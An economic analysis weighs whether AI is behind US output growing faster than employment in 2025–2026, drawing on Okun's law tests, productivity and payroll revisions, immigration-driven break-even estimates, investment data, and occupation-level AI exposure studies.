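The conflict mattered to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because strong growth is a reason to leave interest rates alone and a weakening labor market is a reason to cut them. In *Cutting rates in the face of conflicting data*, an October 2025 speech, Fed governor Christopher Waller (2025) argued that the labor market was softening and supported another cut. Reuters (2025) reported that he wanted a quarter-point cut at the end of that month. Later rate decisions would depend partly on how the conflict between the solid GDP figures and the softening labor market was resolved.

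Waller thought that "something's gotta give" and that either growth would slow to match the labor market or the labor market would recover to match growth. In a speech published in November, he leaned toward slower growth. Private forecasts no longer pointed to accelerating output, so activity seemed closer to the weak jobs data than it had a month before. He also noted that BLS had cut its estimate of average job growth in the second quarter from 150,000 a month to 64,000, which he took as support for trusting surveys and other informal evidence over the first official counts.

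For a few months he looked right. GDP growth slowed sharply in the fourth quarter of 2025, partly because of the government shutdown.

### The Cleveland Fed's test

Dylan Jacobs and Pawel Krolikowski of the Cleveland Fed used data through the third quarter of 2025 to test the claim that Okun's law had failed. They doubted that either output growth or job growth had to change to bring the two back in line.

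Using the difference form, they first found that an extra point of annualized growth went with 0.036 point more unemployment in the 13 quarters from mid-2022, compared with 0.067 point less from 1948 to mid-2022. To see how unusual this was, they re-estimated the coefficient for every three-year window since the 1940s. It has sometimes turned positive in expansions, but some recent windows gave the highest estimates on record.

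The positive slope rests on little variation. GDP growth in those 13 quarters had a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, and the changes in unemployment scattered by roughly 0.1 point around the line. The standard error of the slope is then about

$$\frac{0.1}{1.4 \times \sqrt{13}} \approx 0.02$$

The slope is clearly higher than −0.067 but hard to distinguish from zero. This result comes mostly from a few quarters. In early 2025, GDP shrank slightly and unemployment hardly moved. By the third quarter, GDP was growing quickly while unemployment rose.

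That sequence would be expected if unemployment reacts late, so Jacobs and Krolikowski also used the dynamic form of the law, with two lags. Its errors in recent quarters were small and well within their historical range. The error for the third quarter of 2025 was small because the model included the weak first quarter. The result also held when they estimated the model over rolling windows instead of the full sample. The gap form gave larger errors, but they were also within historical norms. Jacobs and Krolikowski concluded that a slowly rising unemployment rate was compatible with strong growth and did not indicate hidden weakness in the economy.

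Their test is good evidence against a sudden break but much weaker evidence against a slow one. Unemployment rose by 0.7 point over the 13 quarters, or about 0.05 point a quarter, while such an equation is typically off by 0.24 point a quarter. A model that predicted no change in unemployment would also have had small errors in every quarter.

The lagged unemployment terms hide part of a slow drift as well. Suppose AI added $d$ points to unemployment every quarter for several years. After two quarters, both lags would already contain the extra $d$, and the model would carry part of it into its forecast. The residual would shrink to

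$$e = d - (c_1 + c_2)\,d = (1 - c_1 - c_2)\,d$$

If $c_1 + c_2$ were 0.5, for example, the prediction would absorb half of the AI effect. Adding up the residuals over several years makes a slow drift easier to find. The gap form does something similar because it uses levels, and its errors were larger. But a mistake in estimating potential output would produce the same errors.

The rolling coefficient measures only the slope, which faster productivity growth does not change, so it is poor evidence for or against AI. The prediction errors are better evidence because they also reflect changes in the intercept.

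### What changed in 2026

GDP grew at an annualized 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Growth reached 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released in late November. Gross domestic income grew 4.4 percent, in line with GDP.

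Unemployment fell at the same time, to 4.0 percent in November after staying between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October. The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts the November rate at 4.03 percent, the lowest since January 2025 and 0.27 percentage points lower than six months earlier.

These figures fit Okun's law. The economist Menzie Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a running estimate of 2.9 percent for growth in the fourth quarter. If that is right, GDP will have grown by about 3.0 percent over the year. With a slope of 0.40 and a break-even rate of 2 percent, unemployment should then fall by

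$$0.40 \times (3.0 - 2.0) = 0.4 \text{ point}$$

The unemployment rate fell by about 0.5 point between November 2025 and November 2026. With the postwar break-even rate, the line predicts a rise of 0.1 point, so the residual is about −0.6 point. AI-driven displacement would cause a positive residual. Jacobs and Krolikowski's data end too early to include this period, but it is consistent with their reading, since growth picked up, unemployment fell, and the usual negative relationship between them returned. Three or four quarters are too few to estimate a new slope.

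Hours worked did not recover in the same way. The figures in the table are annualized percent growth rates for nonfarm businesses from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

Output grew by 2.6 percent over the year while hours grew by 0.2 percent, so more than nine tenths of output growth came from productivity. This meets the definition of an employment divergence used here, or comes very close. However, productivity has accounted for about 85 percent of output growth since the end of 2019, so the pattern is not new.

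The third-quarter jump in productivity is the largest since 2020, but a single quarter is a poor guide. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947 and somewhat below the pace of the late 1990s. That is faster than the 1.5 percent a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. Growth also varied among firms, with productivity rising 5.0 percent over the year in nonfinancial corporations and falling 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

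Payroll growth is also weak. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. A monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so Berger's six-month average gain of 58,000 jobs a month is more informative. At that pace payrolls grow by about 0.4 percent a year, which is faster than in 2025 but still slow for an economy growing at 3 percent.

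### Did the labor force shrink?

Unemployment can fall while hiring stays weak if few people are joining the labor force. But the labor force decline of a million people over the year to November, which Rainey reports and many commentators repeated, is mostly an artifact of how BLS handles its data.

The household survey interviews about 60,000 households and scales up their answers using Census Bureau population estimates. Each January, BLS switches to new estimates without revising earlier months. The change in 2026 was unusually large. The new estimates included fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women over 65, most of whom do not. BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) applied them to December 2025 and found that they lowered the labor force by 1.4 million and the participation rate by 0.4 percentage point but left the unemployment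 rate unchanged. A comparison of November 2025 with November 2026 therefore uses two different sets of population estimates.

BLS also publishes a corrected version, described in its *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* (2026). Berger finds that the labor force in that series grew by 337,000, or 0.2 percent, over the year. It had grown by more than a million the year before. Labor supply growth has slowed a lot, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as immigration policy, but labor supply has probably not shrunk. Berger expects it to shrink soon, and he warns that another set of population estimates, due within weeks, could change the conclusion about the past year.

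Because the labor force is growing so slowly, Berger estimates that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are enough to hold the unemployment rate steady, so occasional months of job losses are normal. Trend productivity growth has risen by more than half a percentage point since the 2010s while labor force growth has fallen, so their effects on break-even growth partly offset each other.

Some of the improvement in unemployment could still reflect people giving up looking for work. On the new population estimates, participation fell from about 62.1 percent in November 2025 (62.5 percent on the old estimates) to 61.9 percent in October 2026. That 0.2-point drop is equivalent to about 550,000 people. If all of them had stayed in the labor force without finding work, October's unemployment rate would have been about 4.4 percent instead of 4.1, wiping out most of the year's improvement.

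It is an upper limit, and the other evidence suggests a smaller number. An aging population lowers participation in any year. In October, BLS counted 448,000 discouraged workers, down from 644,000 in November 2025. It also counted 6.0 million people outside the labor force who wanted a job, about the same as at the end of 2025. If AI were causing many people to stop looking for work, both counts should have grown.

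The length of job searches is less reassuring. Berger points out that the fall in unemployment over the past year came almost entirely from people who had been out of work for 14 weeks or less. The number out of work for longer has not changed, so the share of unemployed people who had been searching for at least 27 weeks rose to 28 percent in November. Berger regards this as simple arithmetic in an improving market. That is correct for the share, but the number is still high, at about 2.0 million in October 2026 compared with 1.4 million in January 2025.

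### Two readings of the same labor market

Economists' disagreement about the November report bears on the employment divergence. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong". He thinks the economy is at or near full employment and cannot create many jobs because few idle people are left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the same report shockingly weak and described a "low hire, low fire" economy.

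Wages help a little in choosing between them. If employers were competing for scarce workers, pay should be growing faster, but average hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent over the year to November, down from 3.8 percent in the year to December 2025. Prices rose about 3.7 percent, so real pay fell even as productivity rose, which is hard to explain by a shortage of workers alone. Weak demand for labor could explain it, as could AI holding down pay without raising unemployment, but the national average is not enough to distinguish these from an ordinary cooling of wage growth after the inflation of 2022.

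Growth softened for one quarter and then strengthened. Unemployment improved to match it, as Waller had thought it might, but hiring did not rebound, so neither of his two outcomes quite happened. He had assumed that strong growth needs strong hiring, but it does not when productivity is growing by more than 2 percent a year and the labor force by 0.2 percent. Jacobs and Krolikowski were closer to right in arguing that strong productivity growth allowed both trends to continue.

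### How far the figures have moved

Much of this record changed after its first publication. The table compares earlier official figures with the latest ones.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll jobs added in 2025 | 584,000 | 181,000 |
| Unemployment rate, November 2025 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| GDP growth, second quarter of 2026 (annualized) | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| GDP growth, third quarter of 2026 (annualized) | 3.4% | 4.3% |
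| Productivity growth, third quarter of 2026 (annualized) | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Productivity growth, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

BLS revised the job count down and BEA revised output up, and both revisions widened the employment divergence. Monthly payroll figures are revised the most. BLS first put the gain for September 2026 at 29,000, raised it to 60,000 a month later and cut it to 3,000 in December. BLS barely revised the unemployment rate, because it never resets that rate to tax records. The unemployment divergence is therefore easier to measure in real time. GDP revisions also have little effect on it, since raising a quarter's growth by 0.9 point changes the predicted change in unemployment by only 0.9 × 0.067, or 0.06 point.

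Much of an apparent productivity surge in 2009 later vanished, and Jacobs and Krolikowski used past revisions to examine whether the current one might too. They averaged productivity growth over 25 quarters to smooth out noise and compared each first estimate with the figure available now. The current average, through the third quarter of 2025, was 2.3 percent. The median revision to past estimates was +0.26 percentage point, and only about one in ten estimates were revised down. The largest downward revision was less than 0.3 point, so a repeat of it would still leave productivity growth at about 2 percent. Their fitted line predicted an upward revision of 0.24 point.

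This makes a collapse of the average unlikely, and the payroll revision a month later supports that conclusion, since fewer jobs for the same output mean higher productivity. But an average over more than six years, including the pandemic, is weak evidence on whether productivity growth sped up in 2025 or 2026, the period that matters most for AI. The result also held for 12-quarter averages but was less definite for four-quarter averages, the ones a forecaster would most want to use.

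The American pattern did not appear in the euro area, where employment kept pace with output after the pandemic. European firms could buy the same AI systems, but American firms may have adopted them faster.

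## What besides AI can raise output without raising employment?

American output has recently grown with almost no increase in hours worked. AI displacement could explain both trends, as could a mix of ordinary causes.

### Fewer new workers

An economy adds few jobs if few people join its labor force. Economists track this with break-even payroll growth, the number of new jobs a month that holds the unemployment rate steady. Butcher, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target*, a Chicago Fed article, calculate it as the monthly change in

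$$\text{trend payrolls} = P \times \ell^* \times (1 - u^*) \times k$$

Here $P$ is the working-age population, $\ell^*$ is the trend participation rate, $u^*$ is normal unemployment, and $k$ adjusts for differences between the household and payroll surveys.

The Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), by staff economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos, estimates that the potential labor force grew by 1.13 percent in 2024. With a labor force of about 168 million and normal unemployment of about 4.3 percent, that requires

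$$\frac{168{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0113}{12} \times 0.957 \approx 151{,}000 \text{ jobs a month}$$

For 2026 they estimate labor force growth of only 0.04 percent, and the same arithmetic gives about 5,000 jobs a month. More than nine tenths of the drop comes from slower population growth, mainly because of lower immigration. Ageing lowers the trend participation rate, but it reduces labor force growth by only about 0.1 percentage point in 2026, less than in any year of the 2010s.

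Immigration is hard to measure, so estimates of the break-even rate vary. In an October 2025 Dallas Fed article, *Break-even employment declined after immigration changes*, Cheremukhin combined population growth with changes in participation. At the peak in 2023, population growth required about 150,000 new jobs a month and rising participation required nearly 100,000 more. By mid-2025, population growth required about 50,000 and falling participation subtracted 20,000, leaving a break-even rate of about 30,000. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou updated the estimate in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*. They counted a net outflow of 548,000 unauthorized immigrants in 2025, which pushed the estimate below zero. The Kansas City Fed instead used population projections that the Congressional Budget Office published in September 2025.

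| Estimate | Period | Break-even jobs a month | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheremukhin | mid-2025 | 30,000 | recent trend |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | August–December 2025 | −3,000 | recent trend |
| Cheremukhin and colleagues | end of 2025 | 30,000 | constant |
| Federal Reserve | fourth quarter of 2025 | 57,000 | CBO trend |
| Federal Reserve | fourth quarter of 2026 | 5,000 | CBO trend |
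| Kansas City Fed | 2026 | 77,000 | 62.3% |
| Kansas City Fed, no immigration | 2026 | 29,000 | 62.3% |

Butcher and colleagues found that the choice of population data alone could move the break-even rate by up to 66,000 jobs a month after the pandemic, which over a year is about 0.5 percent of the labor force.

These estimates make recent job growth look less strange. Payrolls grew by about 15,000 jobs a month in 2025, while the Federal Reserve break-even rate averaged about 87,000, and unemployment rose. In the six months to November 2026, payrolls grew by 58,000 a month, while the break-even rate was around 10,000, and unemployment fell. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) reports that Murray and Vidangos think that, with a rate this low, it would be normal to lose 100,000 jobs in at least one month of 2026.

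Slow labor force growth does not seem to make unemployment rise more in recessions. *Population Growth and Labor Market Fragility* (de Soyres, Fleck and colleagues, 2026) compares the fastest- and slowest-growing American states around four recessions from 1980 to 2007. In the year before a recession, employment grew about 2 percentage points more slowly in the slow-growing states, and payrolls there fell in about 40 percent of months. Yet unemployment followed almost the same path in both groups. The comparison with today is imperfect because immigration has changed population growth much more abruptly.

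Changes in labor force growth also affect the Okun residual, because they change break-even output growth. In the Federal Reserve figures, potential output growth is 2.7 percent in 2023, 2.6 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, because immigration was enlarging the labor force. Using these rates instead of a constant 2 percent cuts the total residual for the three years from +1.4 to about +0.8 points, less than the 1.2 points that ordinary errors typically add up to over three years.

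For 2026, potential growth falls to 1.4 percent. If each point of output growth above potential lowers unemployment by 0.40 point, output growth of about 3.0 percent should lower it by about 0.6 point. The actual fall was about 0.5 point. Once potential growth reflects the labor force, little unusual unemployment is left for AI to explain.

### Does immigration explain the whole slowdown in hiring?

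Break-even estimates can be circular. In February 2026 Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued that weak job growth had to be close to the break-even rate because unemployment was not rising. Employ America, a policy research group, quotes him calling this "basically the definition of what the break-even point is". But if AI pushed people out of the labor force, by the same reasoning their lost jobs would count as jobs the economy no longer needed.

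The two Dallas estimates of the break-even rate for late 2025 differ by about 400,000 jobs a year. The rate is 30,000 jobs a month if participation stays constant and about −3,000 if it follows its recent decline. Cheremukhin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell in real time how much of the decline in participation reflects a weaker economy.

Mongey (2025), in *Immigration can’t explain declining employment growth*, a Minneapolis Fed article, attributes only 40 to 60 percent of the slowdown to lower immigration. Using preliminary revisions, he estimated that payrolls grew by 121,000 a month in 2024 and shrank by 35,000 a month from May to August 2025, a difference of 156,000. He then calculated the most that immigration could account for. The CBO expected net unauthorized immigration to fall by about 173,000 people a month. If 79 percent were adults and 75 percent of those would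 have worked,

$$173{,}000 \times 0.79 \times 0.75 \approx 103{,}000 \text{ jobs a month}$$

That is 66 percent of the slowdown. Less generous assumptions bring the share down to 55, 51 or even 29 percent.

His other evidence also points to weaker demand for workers. Six industries that employ 78 percent of unauthorized workers and 52 percent of all workers accounted for only 36 percent of the slowdown. Real wage growth fell from 3.6 percent a year in 2023 and 2024 to 2.1 percent in 2025. For the lowest-paid quarter of workers it fell from 3.9 to 1.5 percent, although these workers should have gained most from less competition with immigrants. More people were leaving the labor force.

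Wage growth suggests that weak demand for workers has causes other than AI, though AI could be responsible. AI that does office work should hurt office workers' pay first, but real wage growth slowed much less for the best-paid quarter of workers, from 3.1 to 2.4 percent.

The employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 is also evidence against widespread displacement. Employ America reports that 80.7 percent of this group had jobs in March 2026, the same as the 2024 average, although payrolls had grown by only 22,000 a month over the previous year. Retirement barely affects this rate, and a smaller population does not by itself lower it.

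Slower labor force growth therefore explains most of the missing jobs in 2026, but it cannot explain why output kept growing so fast, since an economy with fewer new workers should normally grow more slowly.

### The AI investment boom

AI can raise GDP before it automates any work, because GDP includes spending on data centers, computers and software. But GDP measures domestic production, so it excludes imported equipment. If a company spends $10 million on construction in Texas and $30 million on servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $40 million and imports rise by $30 million, so GDP rises by only $10 million.

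In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year, although they made up only 4 percent of GDP. Excluding them, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and Furman guessed that faster growth elsewhere might have replaced about half of what the boom added.

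Other economists reached much smaller figures. Gizmodo reports that the St. Louis Fed estimated a share of 39 percent for the third quarter of 2025, while Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth that year. Much of the dispute is about imports. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI-related products rose from 15 percent of US imports in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025.

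Imports also make AI-related investment's contribution to growth swing from quarter to quarter. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) combine investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for imports of computers and parts. They estimate that this investment added about 0.75 percentage point to annualized growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 before the import adjustment and 0.14 point after it. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 point after the adjustment.

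The definition of AI investment matters too. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an August 2026 analysis for the bank ING, tried three versions for the year to the second quarter of 2026:

- All information-processing equipment, software and data center construction accounted for 50 percent of GDP growth.
- A narrower version that leaves out items such as photocopiers and medical instruments accounted for 44 percent.
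- Subtracting net imports of computers and chips from the narrower version left 36 percent.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP growth reached 4.3 percent, computer and software investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports subtracted. The net contribution was close to zero, although this comparison leaves out data center construction. Even that figure is probably a little high, since it includes ordinary office computers and software with no connection to AI.

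The boom also raises output through the stock market. Knightley estimates that households have gained about $33 trillion in financial wealth since late 2022 and spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. He calculates that this adds about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44 percent of GDP. The estimate is rough, since it attributes the entire rise in wealth to AI.

AI investment has a modest effect on the accuracy of Okun's law. If it added 0.7 point to growth for a full year and created no jobs, the law would predict unemployment about 0.3 point too low, which is half of its typical annual error. If it added 0.14 point, the error would be less than 0.1 point. The investment boom also creates some jobs. Rainey reports that manufacturing, helped by AI investment, added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, and construction added 8,000.

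### Working existing staff and machines harder

A restaurant that fills more tables with the same cooks and ovens produces more per hour without new technology. Economists call this higher utilization. To separate it from technical progress, they break down growth in output per hour:

$$\Delta(y-h) = \alpha\,\Delta(k-h) + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta q + \Delta z + \Delta a$$

The left side is growth in output per hour. On the right, $k-h$ is capital per hour, $q$ is the skill of the workforce, $z$ is utilization, and $a$ is utilization-adjusted total factor productivity, the part that the other terms do not explain. $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. The San Francisco Fed infers utilization largely from hours per worker, because nobody can observe effort directly and people who work longer hours usually also work harder.

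Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent over the four quarters ending in the first quarter of 2026, while utilization-adjusted productivity grew by 0.07 percent, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. More capital per hour, a more skilled workforce and higher utilization therefore account for nearly all of the gain in output per hour.

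This is evidence against a broad technology boom in that year, but it does not rule out AI. Servers and software count as capital, so some of AI's effect could appear in the $k-h$ term. Soto and colleagues warn that AI's gains are easy to misattribute between capital and total factor productivity. One year is also a short period for a noisy measure, and this one included the government shutdown and ended before the productivity jump of the third quarter of 2026.

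Changes in who has a job can also raise average productivity. Suppose the net outflow of 548,000 unauthorized immigrants in 2025 included about 325,000 workers, based on Mongey's proportions, and each produced half as much as the average worker. Employment would fall by about 0.2 percent and output by 0.1 percent, so output per worker would rise by 0.1 percent even if no one became more efficient. That is small compared with productivity growth of more than 2 percent a year.

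### The end of pandemic over-hiring

Many firms kept or hired more people in 2020 and 2021 than they turned out to need. As these firms return to a normal size, fewer people do the same work, so output per hour rises. CSIS argues that this explains the recent productivity gains better than AI does.

Labor productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4 percent a year after 2022. Luck found that output grew at about its old pace while annual growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, business output accelerated to about 5 percent a year. He considers the current pattern closer to the period after the 2009 recession, when productivity rose because hours fell.

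His best evidence compares industries. Six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, did not predict which industries cut back on labor after 2022. How much an industry had held on to workers through 2021 did predict the cutbacks, even with the AI measures in the same regression.

His deficit figures imply that the effect could be about 0.7 point of productivity growth a year, roughly two thirds of the recent pickup. He cites a CBO estimate that 0.1 point less productivity growth a year adds about $300 billion to deficits over ten years, and calculates that losing the whole labor-driven part of the pickup would add about $2.2 trillion.

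The comparison with the 1990s does not rule out displacement by AI, which would also hold down hours while output grew at its old pace. Some of the link between over-hiring and later cuts may be mechanical, because an industry with unusually high employment in 2021 is likely to grow more slowly afterward whatever the reason. The industry productivity figures also end in 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work they do now.

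The over-hiring explanation gets weaker with time, because firms can dismiss surplus staff only once, and by late 2026 they had had five years to do it. If output keeps growing while hours stay flat relative to the labor force, over-hiring will no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Interest rates and tariffs

High interest rates discourage hiring by making expansion expensive. The Federal Reserve began raising its policy rate in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took it above 5 percent in 2023. A hiring slowdown that began in 2022 is therefore more consistent with rising interest rates than with AI. Long-term rates later rose again, with the ten-year government bond rate up about one percentage point in the year to October 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*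 (2026) mentions elevated interest rates and inflation as possible reasons for weak hiring.

High interest rates can help cause output and employment to diverge if part of the economy keeps growing despite them. On their own, they should slow both, consistent with Okun's law. Baker notes that investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and Knightley found that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row. If spending moves from apartment blocks to software and servers, total output can grow while construction firms stop hiring. The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how many people firms would have hired at lower rates.

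Tariffs may also have held down hiring. Michael Gapen, chief economist at Morgan Stanley, suggested in October 2025 that companies had absorbed the initial cost of tariffs by accepting lower profits and cutting labor costs instead of raising prices, Lichtenberg reports. That would explain solid spending alongside weak hiring without any role for AI.

### Productivity growth that began before AI spread

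Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that productivity growth picked up before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had spread through the economy. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, and ChatGPT was released about three years into that period. Growth in the latest year was close to the average for the period.

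Several other changes could have raised output per worker. Applications to start businesses jumped in 2020 and stayed high, and new firms often bring new methods. Many workers changed jobs in 2021 and 2022 and may have found work that suited them better. Labor shortages in those years also gave restaurants and warehouses a reason to buy ordering kiosks and sorting machines, which are automation but not the kind of AI this report is about.

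Powell's point is strong evidence that AI did not start the pickup, but weaker evidence that AI is not sustaining it. One-time gains from the pandemic years should fade, so AI might now be replacing them and keeping the average steady. Data by industry do not yet show this clearly. Soto and colleagues found faster productivity growth in industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but the trends for high-, medium- and low-exposure industries had stayed fairly consistent over time.

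### Causes that AI itself influences

AI is partly responsible for some of these rival causes. The investment boom exists because companies expect AI to be profitable, so it is an effect of AI even though it doesn't displace workers. Borrowing to fund AI may also have raised interest rates. Baker describes this as the generally accepted explanation for most of the recent rise in long-term rates, though he is not sure he agrees and suggests that investors may just expect higher policy rates. If the common view is right, AI is slowing hiring in homebuilding by raising interest rates, without automating construction work.

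Over-hiring is another mixed case. A software firm with too many staff might have kept some for the next expansion, but it may let them go if it expects AI to do that work. Utilization can be mixed too, because the remaining staff may use AI to handle a heavier workload. Falling labour force participation could reflect ageing, weak demand or displacement. Ageing and immigration policy are the causes least likely to depend on AI.

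An analyst who controls for interest rates or over-hiring may also remove part of AI's effect. Even if AI contributed to output growth without job growth, that is evidence of automation only if it did so by taking over people's work.

The table shows the changes that each cause should produce on its own. The labor share falls when real hourly pay, measured in the prices of what firms produce, grows more slowly than output per hour. The last row shows AI displacement for comparison.

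| Cause | Unemployment | Participation | Wages | Productivity | Labor share | What would separate it from AI displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less immigration | steady | steady within age groups | up, mostly in jobs immigrants do | little change | steady or up | Slower hiring in industries and states with many immigrants; a steady employment rate at ages 25–54 |
| Ageing population | steady | down | slightly up | little change | steady | The fall in participation disappears after adjusting for age |
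| AI investment boom | slightly down | steady | up in construction | up if the new output needs few workers | slightly down | Removing AI investment, net of imports, removes the extra growth |
| Higher utilization | steady, then down as firms hire | steady or up | up through overtime | up, then fades | down at first | Longer hours; little growth in utilization-adjusted productivity |
| Loss of low-paid jobs | up if workers stay and search | steady or down | average up | average up | little change | Gains disappear when the mix of jobs is held constant |
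| End of over-hiring | up for a time | steady or slightly down | slower growth | up for a time | down for a time | The largest cuts come where firms had kept too many staff, and then stop |
| High interest rates | up | slightly down | slower growth | flat or down | little change | Output also slows in housing and other industries that depend on borrowing |
| Tariffs absorbed by firms | up | slightly down | slower growth | up if firms cut staff | little change, as profits fall too | Cuts come in firms that depend on imports |
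| Other productivity growth | steady if demand keeps pace | steady | up | up | steady | Gains began before AI spread and do not depend on AI exposure |
| AI displacement | up, or steady if people stop looking | down if people stop looking | down in exposed jobs | up in exposed industries | down | Job losses and productivity gains occur together where firms use AI most |

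## Do detailed labor market data point to AI?

National totals can't separate AI displacement from other causes of slow job growth. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the unemployment rate and benefit claims also respond to disasters and the seasons, so a gradual trend like AI adoption is hard to detect in either.

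Data on particular occupations and firms allow a better test. If AI is holding down employment, job growth should be weakest in occupations whose tasks AI can do and in firms that use it. It should also be weaker where people hand whole tasks to AI than where they use it as an assistant.

### How researchers measure AI exposure

Payroll and survey records rarely show who uses AI, so researchers usually infer AI use from a person's occupation. They give each occupation an AI exposure score, an estimate of how many of its tasks AI can do or is already used for.

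Some scores estimate what AI could do. The best known comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the tasks that the Labor Department's O*NET database lists for each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 8 count in full and 6 count half, scores roughly (8 + 3) / 20, or 0.55. The economist Michael Webb measured how far an occupation's tasks overlap with the text of AI patents. Felten, Raj and Seamans compared the abilities an occupation requires with AI applications such as image recognition.

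Other scores are based on what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to O*NET tasks. It also separates automation, where the user delegates the task, from augmentation.

The scores often disagree. A Brookings review of the research notes that several clerical and office jobs rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. If employers cut those jobs, a study based on potential exposure would count the cuts as a sign of AI, but one based on current use would not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) acknowledges that its scores also ignore how customers respond when AI makes a service cheaper.

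### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of an effect comes from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by the GPT-4 exposure score and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

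| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | about +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | about −11% |

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found no sign of widespread job losses. But among the youngest workers, employment in exposed occupations is well below where it would be if it had grown as fast as employment in the other occupations:

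$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

The same calculation gave 15 percent with data through July 2025, so the gap has widened. There is no comparable gap among older workers. Employment of young software developers and customer service workers fell considerably, according to the Stanford lab, while employment of young home health aides grew.

The study's headline number and method have both changed. In the November 2025 edition, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16 percent relative decline after controlling for shocks to individual firms, such as a software company losing customers. They now lead with the simple comparison, which needs no statistical model, and say that the estimates with firm controls are more sensitive. They also discuss the study's weak points, mainly education, at greater length.

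The next table shows why. For workers aged 22 to 25, it gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups of occupations, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. One column uses firms observed since 2018, and the other uses firms observed since 2021.

| Occupational differences held constant | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
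| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but the share of college graduates explains half or more, and what remains is statistically hard to distinguish from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the work that new graduates do, in which case controlling for education removes part of its effect. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors lean toward the AI explanation because they see a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

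Timing is also a weak point, because employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones had returned to about its pre-pandemic level, and it has since fallen below that level.

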